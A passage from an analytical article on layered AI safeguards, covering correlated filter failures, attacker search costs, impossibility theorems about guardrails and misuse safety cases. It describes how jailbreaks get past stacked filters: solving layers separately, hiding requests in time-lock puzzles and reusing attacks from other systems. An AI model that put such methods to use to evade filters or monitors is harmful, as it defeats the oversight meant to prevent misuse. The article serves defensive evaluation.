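nearly seven times the 0.25% that multiplication predicts. An attacker who uses only well-disguised attacks gets through both filters 16.8% of the time (41% × 41%).

The tester and the attacker face the same filters, and the tester's 5% figures are accurate, but they are averages over a mixture of attacks that a competent attacker has no reason to use. An average over attacks therefore can't put an upper limit on how well a chosen attack works. Even with a measured joint pass rate of 0.25%, one attack in 400 could succeed every time while the other 399 always fail.

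Differences in difficulty probably explain part of the overlap between Yang's judges, but the data can't show how much. The estimated share ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss. If two judges share a quirk, a developer may benefit from replacing one of them, but a judge from another company may also miss an action that is hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous.

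### How long a search takes

Suppose an attacker searches for a working attack by trying candidates at random, and one candidate in 1,000 passes each layer. The average number of tries is 1 divided by the chance that a candidate passes every layer, so it depends heavily on whether the layers fail on the same candidates and on what the attacker can see.

| Situation | Average tries, two layers | Average tries, three layers |
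|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently, and the attacker sees only whether the whole attack worked | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| The attacker can solve each layer separately and combine the solutions | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| The same candidates pass every layer | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An attacker who solves the layers separately needs the sum of the attempts for each layer rather than their product. This requires parts that still work when combined and a way to tell which layer blocked an attempt, as McKenzie and colleagues assumed for their composed attack. If the attacker can't combine parts, knowing which layer blocked a random candidate doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed, because a single candidate still has to pass both layers.

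Independent layers therefore don't guarantee a long search. Even if the layers in the second row are completely independent, the attacker needs only 2,000 tries.

A very small correlation can also greatly shorten the search. If two layers each have a pass rate of one in 1,000, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the joint pass rate from one in a million to about 11 in a million, which cuts the average search from 1,000,000 tries to about 91,000. Few tests would be large enough to detect such a correlation, so developers should be especially careful about multiplying very low pass rates.

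Real attackers can improve on candidates that nearly worked, so they don't search at random. A million tries may also be within reach, since UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's filters used about 660,000 queries.

### Can any finite set of guardrails be enough?

Some researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail however many layers a developer adds. The best-known recent attempt is by a scientist at NIST. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The argument has four steps:

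1. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable and blocks them. There are infinitely many such prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words.
2. A checker accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement.
3. Take the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is more than *n* bits long". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
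4. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. A program could then try every possible proof until the checker accepted one, and output the prompt. That program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to write down *n*. When *n* is a million, for example, log<sub>2</sub> *n* is about 20. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement it has just verified.

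It follows that no checker can prove every true statement about prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't establish this. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof. The theorem would hold even for a filter that blocked every prompt, and nobody could jailbreak the model behind that filter. To support Vassilev's conclusion, the proof would need to assume that the system answers ordinary requests and show that it must therefore answer some harmful ones.

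Real models also accept only prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case and makes the more persuasive practical point that there are far too many prompts to test.

NIST announced the result in June 2026 as proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". That claim may well be true, but red-team tests support it better than the proof does. NIST also said that the proof does not show attackers how to find a prompt that gets past the guardrails.

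### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result that is closer to how filters work. Developers usually want a filter to be faster and cheaper than the model it protects. The main theorem has four premises:

- **A fast filter.** The filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's weights.
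- **Varied innocent prompts.** Harmless users send many different prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- **Time-lock puzzles.** There are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but haven't proved it.
- **A cooperative model.** The model finds a puzzle hidden in a prompt, solves it and follows the instruction inside.

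Under these premises, an attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle and make the whole prompt look like innocent text. Only the model has time to solve the puzzle, so the filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. Adding a second fast filter doesn't help if the two filters' combined running time is still much shorter than the model's, because together they amount to one fast filter.

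The cooperative model is the least realistic premise. Ball and colleagues prove that there is some model for which every fast filter fails, and they built that model to cooperate. They acknowledge that it may be contrived but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. Jailbreaks in ciphers that the filter can't read are a crude version of the same problem. But a filter can treat unreadable text as suspicious, whereas the hidden request in the proof reads like ordinary prose.

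The theorem also does not rule out every defence. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle too, though this would take much more computation. An activation probe might detect the request once the model has decoded it. Two further theorems cover filters with much more computing time, but they assume the model has a secret key for decoding the attacker's prompts.

Ball and colleagues prove a result about output filters that holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. The key premise is that neither the filter nor the model can check whether an answer is harmful. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. In the proof, the harm is hidden behind a puzzle that takes far longer to solve than the model takes to write its answer, so someone seeking weapon instructions presumably couldn't read them either.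 The result is more relevant to answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no defence wrapped around a model can eliminate every failure if it preserves the model's usefulness and is continuous, meaning that small changes to the input never cause sudden jumps in what the defence does. Continuity is a strong assumption for text, and a filter that blocks everything above a threshold is not continuous.

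None of these theorems gives the probability that an attack will pass a real stack or the time someone would need to find one that does. A weakness could go undiscovered for as long as a stack is in use, and a stack could be broken on its first day even if none of the theorems apply to it. For a decision about whether to release a model, the effort needed to find an attack matters more than whether one exists.

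### How safety cases treat several layers

A safety case has to show how the remaining risk depends on the strength of the safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to argue that the risk of misuse is low. One is that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The other is that safeguards keep people from using it, and layers matter only to this second argument.

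The most detailed public example is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at UK AISI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. It describes a hypothetical developer whose system has refusal training, an input filter, an exchange filter, identity checks and account bans. The developer has red-teamers attack all the layers except the bans at once and records how long each person takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests, rather than multiplying the layers' pass rates. If two layers share a weakness, the red-teamers can exploit it, and the times will be shorter.

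The developer tests account bans separately because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. Red-teamers learn when the system would have banned them, and the developer adds the time they would have needed to get a new account, which a different team measures. Adding times requires a weaker assumption than multiplying probabilities does. It assumes only that getting a new account takes about as long in practice as it did in the separate test.

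The next step turns time into risk. Suppose a person with an unguarded model makes *Q* useful requests a day and *r* requests in total, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes *E*(*r*) extra days. The model assumes that

*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*),

where *p* is the chance of success after a given number of days. If 100 requests at five a day would take 20 days, and evading the safeguards takes another 30, the person has the same chance of success after 50 days as they would otherwise have had after 20. Many people would give up before then, and that is how the safeguards reduce the risk.

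Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes every safeguard useless. In their illustration, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer who can respond within one month has enough time. This is a sensible way to handle a shared weakness because it doesn't require estimating the correlation between layers. However, the three months come from example settings, and the simulation assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try. The approach also suits slow projects by novices with less than $30,000, and would offer little reassurance about a harm that takes only a few requests.

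The calculation also includes attacks that transfer from other systems, because the red team can use jailbreaks from the internet or black markets, as a real attacker could. Testing continues after release, so if a jailbreak made for another company's model works on this one, the measured evasion time should fall.

Official guidance is less specific about combining evidence. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends red-teaming "either all safeguards combined or individual components" and then bringing the evidence together in a justification. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), developers do both because tests of single components locate weaknesses more precisely, while tests of the whole system can expose failures that appear only when the components work together.

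### When multiplying would be justified

To justify multiplying two layers' pass rates, a developer would have to show that the second layer's pass rate on attacks that passed the first (its conditional pass rate) equals its pass rate on all attacks. This takes a large test. If each layer passes 5% of attacks, a test of 4,000 attacks would leave about 200 that passed the first layer. Suppose ten of those also passed the second, as independence predicts. The 95% confidence interval for the conditional pass rate would run from about 2.4% to 9%, so the true rate of attacks passing both layers could be nearly twice the product.

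By then the developer would also have measured the joint pass rate directly and would have little need to estimate it by multiplying. Developers are most tempted to multiply when joint failures are too rare to measure, which is also when it is hardest to check the assumption that the layers fail independently.

The agreement would have to hold for each kind of attack separately, including the kinds most likely to succeed, since an overall average can hide a minority of well-disguised attacks. It would also have to hold for attacks optimised against one layer and for attacks optimised against both. With three or more layers, testing each pair isn't enough. For example, one of four attacks might pass all three layers while each of the others passes a different single layer. Each layer then passes half the attacks and each pair passes a quarter, as independence predicts. But all three layers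 together also pass a quarter, whereas independence predicts an eighth.

Developers would also need to test the layers in their real order. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* notes that its formula describes layers that read the same input, but a defence that rewrites a prompt changes what the next layer receives.

Seemingly minor details of the test can also change the answer. Some of Yang's layers could send an action to a human reviewer, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether this counted as catching the action. In 50 of 112 batches, a provider also ran a different version of one judge than Yang had requested. A developer should therefore decide what counts as a pass before testing and record which version of each layer produced each result.

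### What layers add without independence

A second layer helps whenever it stops anything that the first lets through, even if the two aren't independent. In the opening example, a correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit expected from multiplying the pass rates, but adding the second filter still cuts the pass rate from 5% to 2.6%. Each filter also blocks some harmless requests. If two filters each block 1% of them, together they block between 1% and 2%. The developer could instead have made one filter strict enough to block the same share of harmless requests, so a fair comparison is between the pair and that stricter filter.

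Layers can also make an attacker easier to catch, because a longer search produces more blocked attempts. Return to the layers that one candidate in 1,000 passes, and suppose monitoring catches the attacker on 0.5% of blocked attempts. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and monitoring catches a share *d* of the failures, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

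| Defence | Average tries | Chance of success before getting caught |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, or two that the same candidates pass | 1,000 | 17% |
| Two layers, where half the candidates that pass one also pass the other | 2,000 | 9% |
| Two layers that the attacker solves separately | 2,000 | 3% |
| Two independent layers, where the attacker sees only joint success | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |

An attacker who can solve two layers separately has to search only twice as long as for one, but the chance of success falls from 17% to 3% because the attacker must avoid detection during both searches. Even the half-overlapping layers nearly halve the chance of success. These figures assume that getting caught ends the attack, so they overstate the protection if an attacker can open another account.

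NIST reports that Vassilev also aims to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. He recommends constant red-teaming, frequent guardrail updates, and preparations to limit the damage from successful attacks. He warns that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system with the same weakness.

Transfer weakens the argument that extra layers help by making attacks take more effort. Someone who practises on a proxy or receives a finished attack makes few failed attempts on the target itself, so monitoring has little to detect. Extra layers still protect against such an attacker if the attack fails on at least one of them.
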